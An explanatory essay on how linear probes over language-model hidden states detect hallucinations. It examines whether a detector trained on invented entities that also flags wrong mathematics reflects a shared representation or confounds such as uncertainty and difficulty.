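# What a learned error detector has learned when it catches a new kind of mistake

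## How probes read a model's hidden states

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes cite court cases that never happened or get sums wrong, and their wrong sentences look much like their correct ones. An error detector is a classifier that scores how likely a piece of a model's output is to be wrong. Some error detectors check each claim against the web, which is slow and expensive. Others look only for a pattern associated with mistakes in the numbers the model computes while it writes.

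Researchers train an error detector on examples of one kind of mistake, and sometimes it also works on another. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained one on invented names, dates and citations and found that it also flagged wrong answers to mathematics problems. This is usually called transfer, meaning above-chance performance on a kind of mistake absent from the training data. What the detector has learned when it transfers is an open question, and any answer depends on what the detector measures.

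### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun it stands for. A small network, the multi-layer perceptron, then transforms each position's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum:

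h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + perceptron output

A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) centres its experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. A 300-token answer from this model produces 8,400 hidden states.

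Anyone building a detector has to choose which hidden states to use. Azizian and colleagues mostly use the token that ends the answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, uses the last token of the answer proper, such as the end of a number. Obeso and colleagues score every token, at a layer about 95% of the way up the model, so that the detector can flag a name as it appears. The choice matters because a state at the end of an answer can carry traces of everything before it, including the answer's length and wording.

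### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) set out the linear version, and the recipe has barely changed since:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The detector computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ converts the total, including b, to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of 3,584, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, adding b gives 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the detector's estimate of the chance of a mistake is about 65%.

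The weights come from labelled examples. Give each mistaken item the label y = +1 and each correct item y = −1. Fitting then means finding the w and b that make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b)))

The toy item above has a loss of 0.44 if it is a mistake and 1.04 if it is correct, since the detector would then have favored the wrong label. Azizian and colleagues use the same loss with the signs reversed because they predict correctness. They also penalize large weights, which matters because 3,584 adjustable numbers can fit many chance patterns in a few thousand examples. The problem is convex, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution. Fitting the detector does not change the language model.

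Hidden states from the same piece of text resemble each other, so the data for training and testing a probe must be split carefully. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes the states of models reasoning step by step, therefore divides the data by question into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. A random split of the states could have put parts of the same chain of reasoning in both the training and test data.

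We call w a direction because a linear probe's score depends only on how far a state lies along w. Movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score. For example, adding (3, −8, 0) to the toy state moves it a long way, but w·(3, −8, 0) = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the score is still 0.65. The states with w·h + b = 0 form a flat boundary where the score is exactly 0.5.

Lu uses a simpler method to get a direction, averaging the hidden states of each class and subtracting one average from the other. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that the same directions can be used to intervene on a model as well as to measure it. In steering, researchers add a direction to the hidden states while the model runs to see whether its output changes.

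Fitting finds a direction w along which the labelled mistakes in the training data tend to lie further than the correct items. Any property that separates the two groups can produce such a direction, so the fit alone doesn't justify calling w "the mistake direction".

### AUROC, worked by hand

The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the chance that a random mistaken item scores higher than a random correct one, with ties counting as half. Say three mistaken answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

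| | Correct: 0.7 | Correct: 0.3 | Correct: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken: 0.9 | right order | right order | right order |
| Mistaken: 0.6 | wrong order | right order | right order |
| Mistaken: 0.4 | wrong order | right order | right order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is informative too, because it means the detector ranks items backwards.

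Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on how common mistakes are. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, 17% of one model's states belonged to the class the probe was meant to detect. A probe that always predicted "no" would have been right 83% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC also does not depend on the absolute size of the scores. Halving all six scores in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.78, but an alarm set at 0.5 now never goes off. When a detector of invented names is transferred to arithmetic, it can therefore rank wrong sums above right ones and have a high AUROC, even though the alarm threshold chosen for names is useless there.

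### Kinds of mistake

An invented entity is a person, work or thing that does not exist. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi's "famous airplane kick". A false relation links real entities incorrectly, as in the claim that Messi acquired the club Paris Saint-Germain, when the club acquired Messi. A contradiction of a supplied source conflicts with a document the model was given, as when an article gives a company's founding year as 1998 and the model's summary gives 1989. An arithmetic slip is a calculation error, such as 14 × 14 = 197 instead of 196.

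An invalid reasoning step draws a conclusion that does not follow, as in "All squares are rectangles, and this figure is a rectangle, so it is a square." Because failures compound from step to step, the position of the error matters as much as its presence. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) therefore targets the first step that leaves a coherent path.

The boundaries between error types are unclear and differ between classification schemes. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) classifies "Thomas Edison invented the telephone" as an entity error, though Edison and the telephone both exist and only the link between them is false. Mishra and colleagues leave numerical and logical errors out of their scheme. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts mistakes into eleven types and puts flawed reasoning in the same type as self-contradiction. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and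 Rykov (2026) mapped many such schemes onto each other and found that some categories repeatedly corresponded, but none were exactly equivalent.

The training data of Obeso and colleagues has the same problem. They told the annotating model to check that each entity was correct in its context as well as real, and some of the longer spans it marked were false statements about real people and institutions. So a detector described as finding invented entities was also trained on some false relations. Its success on false relations would therefore be weak evidence of transfer, and sums are a cleaner test.

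Different mistakes may also affect a model's hidden states differently. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit addition and could recover both the model's answer and the correct answer from the hidden states, even when the two differed. Their error detectors predicted correctness with over 90% accuracy. A detector could do that by comparing the two answers, but for an invented citation there is often no correct citation to compare it with.

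### False, unsupported, or judged wrong by the model

Three properties of a claim are easy to confuse: whether it is false, whether it lacks support, and whether the model labels it wrong when asked.

A claim is unsupported when neither its designated source nor established fact backs it. Such a claim can still be true. Mishra and colleagues give the example that Messi enjoys singing for his family in his free time, which may well be true, but no evidence on the web confirms or refutes it. A false claim can also have support from its source, as when a summary repeats an error in the article. Belikova and Rykov add a third case, a true statement that the designated source does not contain. Benchmarks that test faithfulness to a source can count this as a mistake even though established fact backs it.

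The model's own verdict on its answer, or self-judgement, is different again. Lu measures it by asking the model in a separate turn whether its answer is correct, then comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In Lu's illustration, the model wrongly answers 197 to 14 × 14, then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. The accuracy of self-judgement depends on the material. When Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether their own sentences contained hallucinations, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers and between 0.58 and 0.68 on long texts.

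A detector learns to predict whichever property its labels record. Obeso and colleagues labelled an entity as hallucinated both when the evidence went against it and when the annotator found too little information to decide, so their training labels track lack of support. Their labels for mathematics record whether the final answer is wrong. A wrong sum is also unsupported, but a detector trained on entities that also works on sums has still generalized from one labelling rule to another.

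### Token entropy, perplexity and semantic entropy

Models are often uncertain where they are wrong, and there are several ways to put a number on that. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Suppose a model is about to name the capital of France and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London". Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230, or about 0.94. If the probabilities were 0.98 for "Paris" and 0.01 for each of the others, the entropy would be about 0.11.

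Perplexity depends on the probability p of the token that the model actually wrote. For one token it is e^(−log p), or 1/p. If the model in the example writes "Paris", its perplexity is 2, and if it writes "London", it is 10, while the entropy is 0.94 either way. For a passage of N tokens, the usual formula averages the log probabilities first, giving e^(−(1/N) Σ log p). The probability of a whole sequence shrinks as it gets longer, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain in *Semantic Uncertainty*, so without averaging, the uncertainty measure would partly reflect length.

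Both quantities mix doubt about what to say with doubt about how to phrase it, a weakness that *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) stresses. Semantic entropy tries to isolate doubt about meaning. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to the same question, put two answers in one cluster if each implies the other, add up the probabilities within each cluster c, and take the entropy over clusters:

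SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Their example gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these strings is again 0.94. The first two strings mean the same thing, so there are only two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. Obeso and colleagues use a version that counts samples, so nine answers out of ten meaning Paris would give the same 0.33. Ten identical wrong answers give zero, and no entropy measure can detect a mistake that the model repeats with full confidence.

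### Confounds, and the two explanations

A confound is a property, such as length, that accompanies mistakes in the data and could produce the detector's score by itself. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested probes meant to find the step at which a chain of reasoning fails, in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. No single probe located the step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the chain. The probes may have used more than length, but their accuracy is no evidence that they did.

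*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) repeats the old warning that a probe can be accurate without reading the property it is named for. For example, Barez and colleagues mention that a probe for parts of speech can succeed by picking up word frequency. One common safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A large gap suggests that the original probe isn't just memorising its examples, but it doesn't rule out a confound, so Barez and colleagues are too generous in treating it as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property. Random labels are unrelated to the confound as well as to the property, so a probe that reads only length would also show a large gap. A more direct check, used in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), is to test how much hidden states add to a baseline that already combines several kinds of information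 from the output.

A detector that relies on a confound can still be useful as long as the confound correlates with mistakes. But a confound can explain transfer only if it correlates with both the kind of mistake in the training data and the new kind. Uncertainty is an obvious candidate, since a model may spread its probability over many options both when it gives an obscure surname and when it gives the digits of a hard multiplication.

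That leaves two explanations for why a detector trained on invented names also catches wrong sums. On the shared-representation account, the model has a representation of unsupported claims that is common to both kinds of mistake, and the detector's direction picks it up. On the confound account, the detector picks up something else that accompanies both kinds of mistake, such as uncertainty, unfamiliar entities, length or wording. It would then transfer just as well even if the model had no common representation of unsupported claims.

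## A detector of invented entities that also flags wrong mathematics

The evidence that a detector of invented entities also catches wrong mathematics comes mainly from one experiment. Obeso and colleagues wanted a detector that needed little enough compute to run on every token while a model generates text. The mathematics test was secondary and covered 500 problems and two models. How much we can conclude from it depends on what the training labels recorded and how the team scored the solutions.

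### Prompts and labels

Training such a detector requires text that mixes true and invented details. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and built a set about ten times larger called LongFact++. Most of the new prompts were questions on narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Another 500 asked for biographies, about 1,000 for references on research topics, and 500 for the background of landmark American court cases. Less famous cases led to too many refusals. Every prompt ended with a request for as many specific names, numbers, places and dates as possible, which pushes a model to invent some of them.

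Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". This cost about $0.70 per answer.

The last two labels both count as hallucinated, so claims that the sources contradict and claims that Claude couldn't verify are treated alike in training. For example, a model describing the background of *Riley v. California*, a Supreme Court case about searching mobile phones, falsely dated the shooting in the case to April 13, 2010. The sources give August 2, 2009. The model also wrote that the police seized a BlackBerry Curve 8330. Claude noted only that the sources mention a phone without giving the model. Riley may well have owned that BlackBerry, but the claim gets the same training label as the false date. Claude also had instructions to be sceptical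 of obscure claims and not to guess, so the labels partly reflect how obscure a claim is.

In one of several checks on the labels, Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator search the web for evidence on 50 random spans. The annotator agreed with Claude on 42 of them, or 84%. With so few spans, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

In a larger check, the team had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation and insert 904 known mistakes into 100 of them. Claude caught 729, a recall of 80.6%, and missed the other 175 only because it never selected them for checking. But it rejected 15.8% of the spans it checked in unaltered text, so a fair number of true statements probably carry the "hallucinated" label in the training data. Obeso and colleagues add that real hallucinations are probably harder to verify than facts from Wikipedia.

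### Training on the highest-scoring token

The simpler of their two detectors is a linear probe that scores every token. The labels cover whole spans, though, and the mistake may sit in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only "02" is wrong. Their training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ over tokens [weight × log loss of the token's score] + ω · Σ over labelled spans [log loss of the highest score in the span]

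The log loss is −log p for a hallucinated item with score p and −log(1 − p) for a supported one. Tokens inside labelled spans have a weight of 10, and all others have a weight of 1. ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, which shifts the emphasis from single tokens to spans.

Suppose the three tokens of an invented date score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token-by-token loss is 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 4.02, and nearly all of it comes from the low scores on the first two tokens, which may be harmless. The span loss depends only on the highest score, 0.9, and is 0.11. For a supported date with the same scores, the span loss would be 2.30, and only lowering the highest score would reduce it.

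Only the token-by-token part covers text outside the labelled spans, and its weight falls to zero by the end of training, so the pressure to keep scores low on ordinary text fades too. This matters for mathematics because a worked solution has no labelled spans.

The second detector adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a large model by training a small number of added weights. Much of a layer's work is multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072. Obeso and colleagues put these adapters in every layer before the probe and trained them together with the probe.

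The LoRA detector is usually more accurate, but its success is weaker evidence about what the original model represents. When a linear probe works, the information was already in the hidden states. The adapters change the hidden states, so they may have strengthened a faint pattern or created a new one. With the default settings, they also made the smaller model worse. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the original model's only 34% of the time. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original outputs fixed this and barely lowered the detector's AUROC, from 0.894 to 0.890.

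Obeso and colleagues also noticed that lightly constrained adapters sometimes made the model more cautious. In one case, the model named the wrong referee for a match and then added that it could not confirm the name. They call these examples anecdotal and saw the effect only when the probe was on the final layer.

### The results on mathematics

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, two open models from Meta, each wrote one solution to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and another language model judged whether the final answer was correct. Because the solutions contain no labelled entities, Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and did the same for perplexity and token entropy. For semantic entropy, they compared the final answers of ten more sampled solutions to each problem.

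The table gives each method's AUROC and its recall, the share of wrong solutions it catches when the threshold allows false alarms on 10% of the correct ones.

| Method | AUROC, 8B | AUROC, 70B | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.714 | 0.780 | 16% | 43% |
| Token entropy | 0.782 | 0.689 | 45% | 32% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.852 | 0.793 | 58% | 40% |
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.864 | 57% | 69% |
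| LoRA probe | 0.885 | 0.875 | 69% | 65% |

The linear probe does about as well on mathematics as on the long factual answers it was built for, even though its training data contained no mathematics problems. On the long factual answers, its AUROC is 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.87 for the larger.

On the smaller model, however, the linear probe and semantic entropy perform about equally well. Semantic entropy's AUROC is 0.007 higher, but that is well within sampling error. The published table has no error bars, but with 500 problems an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. On the larger model, the linear probe leads by 0.07 and catches far more of the wrong solutions at the same rate of false alarms. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, although ten samples give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy.

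The linear probe doesn't always outperform the uncertainty measures on facts either. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, plain token entropy scored 0.938 for the smaller model, while the linear probe scored 0.918. The probe's clear advantage is on long text, where none of the uncertainty measures scored above 0.76.

On the mathematics result, Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly target reasoning errors, that the probes may have learned "a broader signal of model correctness", and that how far this goes needs more study. They don't consider the detector ready for production. When they made the 70B model abstain as soon as any token scored above 0.5, its accuracy on the factual questions it still answered rose from 28% to 50%. But it attempted only 19% of the questions, down from 76%, and lost more than half of its correct answers.

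### What the mathematics test leaves open

Each solution is judged by its highest token score, regardless of where that score occurs. If a model drops a minus sign in the third line and the detector's score peaks at a harmless word in the ninth, the solution still counts as a success for the detector. The result therefore shows that wrong solutions tend to contain higher peaks than correct ones, but not that the peaks fall on the mistakes. Longer solutions also have more tokens, and so more chances of a high peak, and Obeso and colleagues report no control for length.

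They report no control for difficulty either. Each model wrote one scored solution per problem, so a wrong solution is always compared with a correct solution to a different problem. If hard problems raise the detector's scores whether or not the model solves them, the AUROC will be high even if the detector doesn't recognize errors. Sampling several solutions to the same problem would show whether the detector ranks the wrong ones above the correct ones when difficulty is held constant.

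The worry about difficulty is serious because a model's hidden states carry a lot of information about how well it will do before it has written anything. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. In mathematics, probes trained on a different model's hidden states worked about as well as probes trained on the model's own, even on problems that only one of the two models solved. The probes were probably picking up properties of the problem that any competent model represents, and difficulty is the natural candidate. A detector that runs over a whole solution has access to the same information.

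The training data were also closer to mathematics than the phrase "invented entities" suggests. Besides long answers, the detectors for the two Llama models trained on TriviaQA answers, 2,000 for the smaller model and 1,000 for the larger. Obeso and colleagues kept only the trivia questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The labels on these answers record whether the answer is correct, as do the labels on MATH. The team also built detectors for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B without any trivia, but they report no mathematics results for those models. The mathematics result therefore comes only from detectors that had trained on right and wrong answers.

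The training data also included numbers. A random sample of 50 labelled spans includes "43.5 meters", "0.5 mg/L" and "15 patients". Some spans are whole claims, so the detector had trained on doubtful quantities, statements and names, though the quantities were ones a model recalls rather than calculates. A false date and a botched factorization still have little in common as text, so the detector's ability to flag wrong mathematics needs explaining.

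### Long answers, short answers and other models

Obeso and colleagues ran two further experiments that help narrow down what the detector depends on. The first used linear probes on the smaller Llama model to compare training on long and short answers. When tested on trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long text, and training them on more trivia didn't close the gap.

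Obeso and colleagues take this as a reason to collect the expensive long-form labels. It also suggests that training on different sets of labelled mistakes leads to different directions. If both kinds of training had found the same direction, the two probes should have done about equally well on both tests. They probably differ because a trivia answer is right or wrong as a whole, so a general sign that the question is hard can be enough. A long answer mixes true and false details about one subject, so the detector has to separate tokens within the same text. The mathematics test is like trivia because each solution gets a single verdict.

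In the second experiment, the team trained a LoRA detector for each of five models and ran it on text that the other four had written. Its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Detectors built on larger models did better, although they also had more adapter parameters. All the detectors did better on text from smaller models, perhaps because large models write true statements that a detector built on a small model can't identify as true. Which model wrote the training text also made little difference. A detector on Mistral-Small-24B worked almost equally well whether it was trained on answers from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B.

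Transfer across models can mean two things. Obeso and colleagues ran the other model's text through the detector's own model, so the detector always received the kind of hidden states it had trained on. Applying a detector directly to another model's hidden states is much harder. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on one model's raw hidden states and applied it to another's. Across five pairs of models, the AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as random guessing. Using features that described how the hidden states in an answer relate to one another raised the AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67.

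In the cross-model test, the detector's model had not chosen the words it was processing, so the detector can't have needed the writing model's uncertainty about what to say next. It had only the text and its own model's processing of that text to work from. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture features of factuality that models share. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the probes respond to dates that are surprising or names that are unfamiliar to the detector's own model, or to the wording of shaky claims, which is available to every model. It also isn't direct evidence about mathematics, because only the two Llama models had a mathematics test set.

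Some information about correctness seems to be private to the model that answers. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at factual questions on which one model was right and the other wrong, each model's own hidden states had a small advantage, about 5%, in predicting whether it would be right. They found no such advantage in mathematics.

### Later tests between facts and mathematics

No one seems to have directly replicated the test of whether a detector trained on entity labels also flags wrong mathematics. The follow-up closest in design, Liang and Wang's *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), reused the LongFact and LongFact++ labels. It compared linear probes with small neural networks on long factual answers, medical questions and trivia, but not on mathematics. It reports an AUROC on LongFact of 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.95 for the neural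 network. These figures need some caution because AUROC and accuracy match to four decimal places in every row of the paper's table, which looks like a reporting error.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) describes similar probes from the interpretability company Goodfire. Its researchers took answers by Google's Gemma to LongFact++ prompts and had Gemini 2.5 label them using web search. They trained one probe to locate entities and another to classify each one as hallucinated or not. They wanted to get the model to correct or retract its false claims, so both the training data and the goal concerned facts.

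Other researchers have trained detectors on mathematics and then tested them in other fields. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models of up to 8 billion parameters to mark wrong tokens in mathematical solutions. They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100. Their largest detector scored 65 on flawed solutions to MATH problems, and it also outperformed the untrained model in science and finance. It scored only 49 and 41 on two sets of programming problems, but adding code to the training data raised these scores to 74 and 70.

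The same detector's F1 on MATH problems fell from 65 to 41 when the solutions came from Gemini-2.0-Flash instead of GPT-4o-mini, which produced the detector's training text. Obeso and colleagues saw a much smaller loss between models, but the two losses aren't strictly comparable, because F1 at a fixed threshold falls if all the scores shift, even when the scores still rank the examples well.

Two papers on ordinary probes are more discouraging. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on mistakes in MATH reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice questions that the paper uses to test commonsense reasoning. The paper concludes that errors in the two domains lie along different directions. But even probes trained on ARC reached only 0.63 to 0.69, so there was little signal for a transferred probe to find. *Monitoring the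 Internal Monologue* (2026) reports inconsistent results within mathematics. Its max-pooled probes scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on MATH, but between 0.31 and 0.76 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so some tended to rank the solutions backwards. The paper also tried features that track how a probe's score changes during the reasoning. These helped within each dataset but gave no gain when transferred between them.

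*No Answer Needed* (2025) most closely matches the original test's transfer from facts to mathematics. It trained linear probes on TriviaQA questions to predict, before the model answers, whether the answer will be correct. On GSM8K, the probes stayed near chance no matter how much trivia they had trained on, and the paper concludes that the direction for factual correctness does not align with reasoning tasks.

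The probes in *No Answer Needed* received only the question, while those of Obeso and colleagues ran over the whole solution, so the two results need not contradict each other. The failure is evidence against one simple explanation of the original result, that hard trivia questions and hard mathematics problems produce similar signals for a linear probe before the model starts writing. If they did, the trivia-trained probes should have had some success on GSM8K. Whatever the entity detector picks up in mathematics may therefore appear only as the model writes the solution, either at the mistake itself or in how the model writes when a problem is difficult for it.

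## The inference from transfer to a shared representation

If a detector trained on invented names also flags wrong sums, the model may represent unsupported claims in the same way in both cases. This hypothesis has a strong version and a weak one, which predict different results.

### Strong and weak versions

A domain here is a subject together with a question format, such as trivia questions or arithmetic word problems. The domain's shift is a vector s, the average hidden state of its mistaken items minus the average hidden state of its correct ones.

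In the strong version, a single direction v marks lack of support in every domain. Unsupported claims lie further along v than supported ones because they are unsupported, so v·s is positive everywhere. In the weak version, the directions for different domains only overlap, and the cosine between some of them is clearly above zero. Suppose three shifts lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°. Neighbouring shifts have a cosine of 0.5, but the outer two have a cosine of −0.5, so a detector trained on one of the outer two would tend to rank the other's items backwards.

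If the strong version is true, a detector trained in any one domain should do better than chance in all the others, and training on more domains should improve detection in a domain held out for testing. If the weak version is true, transfer should be uneven, and stronger between domains whose directions are closer.

A direction that works in many domains does not establish the strong version. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a handful of shifts can be nearly perpendicular, and their sum will still have a positive dot product with each. Azizian and colleagues trained separate probes on seven datasets and added up the weights. The summed probe did about as well as one trained on all seven datasets together, and only slightly worse than the separate probes. So one direction can flag mistakes in seven domains that have nothing in common. The strong version can be tested only in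 domains that were not used to find v.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from transfer to a shared representation of unsupported claims runs as follows:

1. The detector beats chance on a new kind of mistake.
2. It never trained on that kind.
3. So it reads a property that both kinds of mistake share.
4. That property is lack of support.

Whether a detector beats chance depends on the measure. Many papers report F1, and a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of mistaken items. If 54% of items are mistaken, that F1 is 0.70. *HalluScan* (2026) found that differences in how often hallucinations occurred dominated its transfer results. The hallucination rate was 93% for its scientific answers and 2.5% for its commonsense answers. Thresholds tuned where hallucinations were common gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other domains where they were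 common, and 0.06 on commonsense answers.

AUROC avoids this problem, but *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC. A backward ranking then counts as a success. An uninformative detector will also average a little above 0.5, because chance deviations from 0.5 in either direction raise its score.

Mistakes can be more or less new to a detector. Moving from one set of factual questions to another changes the dataset but hardly changes the kind of mistake. The detectors of Obeso and colleagues had already been trained on doubtful quantities and wrong trivia answers when they were tested on mathematics.

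A detector that works in a new domain need not measure a single property common to both domains, because a weighted sum of thousands of numbers can combine several properties. Suppose the wrong answers in the training data tend to be long and to concern obscure people. Training can give weight to both features. In a new domain with no people in it, length alone may lift the detector above chance, even if it contributed little to the original result.

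A transfer experiment shows at most that the detector's score goes up with mistakes in both datasets. Uncertainty, difficulty and lack of support could each explain this, and the labels don't distinguish between them. To conclude that the common property is lack of support, researchers have to rule out the alternatives with another experiment.

In an early test of transfer, Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and commonsense puzzles, and tested every probe on every dataset. The probes used the hidden states at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, most of the transfer scores were above 0.5, which looks like support for a shared representation.

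Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the score of a detector that needs no training, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw number that the model turns into a token's probability. The transferred probes rarely beat this detector. Within a single dataset, the probes had a clear advantage, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.92 against 0.71 on mathematics. Most of that advantage disappeared across datasets, except between those that call on similar skills, such as recalling facts or commonsense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness.

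The subtraction removes much of the case for a shared representation, but it doesn't establish that the probes read uncertainty. Two detectors with the same AUROC can be wrong about different items, in which case combining them would work better than using either alone. Comparing their AUROCs can't reveal this. Orgad and colleagues also don't explain an asymmetry in transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics. The cosine between two probes is the same in both directions, so their overlap can't explain the asymmetry without another factor, such as a difference in noise between the datasets.

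Other properties might transfer as well. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) scores how unstable a model becomes as a conversation continues and reports robust transfer between many pairs of six datasets. If wrong answers on any subject tend to become unstable under follow-up questions, a detector can transfer by detecting that instability.

### Why failed transfer is ambiguous too

A detector can also fail to transfer even when the strong version is true. Suppose that in every domain mistakes shift the hidden states by one unit along a shared direction v, and by two units along a direction for a cue specific to the dataset, such as a turn of phrase. Call the cue directions a and b for datasets A and B. They are perpendicular to v and to each other, and the states vary around their averages with a standard deviation of one unit in every direction.

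A probe that uses the difference between the averages then points along v + 2a if it trains on A, and along v + 2b if it trains on B. The cosine between the two is 1/5, or 0.2. When scores are normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the average scores of mistaken and correct items in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives:

| Direction | Tested on | d | AUROC |
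|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | A | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| Trained on A | B | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| v itself | A or B | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Trained on A | A dataset where A's cue is reversed | −1.34 | 0.17 |

By construction, the two datasets share a direction, v, with an AUROC of 0.76 in both, although the cosine of 0.2 and the drop from 0.94 to 0.62 might suggest that they have little in common. If the cue is reversed, for example because wrong answers are long in one dataset and short in the other, the probe ranks items backwards even though v is still there. The arithmetic is the same whether v represents lack of support or uncertainty.

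CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, draw the same conclusion from their own probes' failure to transfer. They write that the probes may have overfitted to confounds in each dataset, or that there may be no consistent signal to find. They suggest training on a mixture of many tasks, since a probe that can't rely on any one dataset's cue has to use what the datasets share. In the worked example, a probe trained on six datasets with six different cues would reach about 0.71 on a seventh, compared with 0.62 for a probe trained on one.

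### The angles between probes

Azizian and colleagues ran that kind of test by training a linear probe on each of seven datasets and testing it on the other six. Three of the datasets ask general factual questions (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), two contain mathematics problems (SVAMP and GSM8K), one tests reading comprehension (SQuAD) and one covers biology (BioASQ). The probes trained on the three factual datasets worked on one another's questions, while those trained on biology and mathematics mostly worked only in their own fields.

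Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, scored above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call the low values near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even 0.2 would be unlikely to occur by chance. Plain cosine similarity also ignores that hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, which a covariance-weighted similarity would account for.

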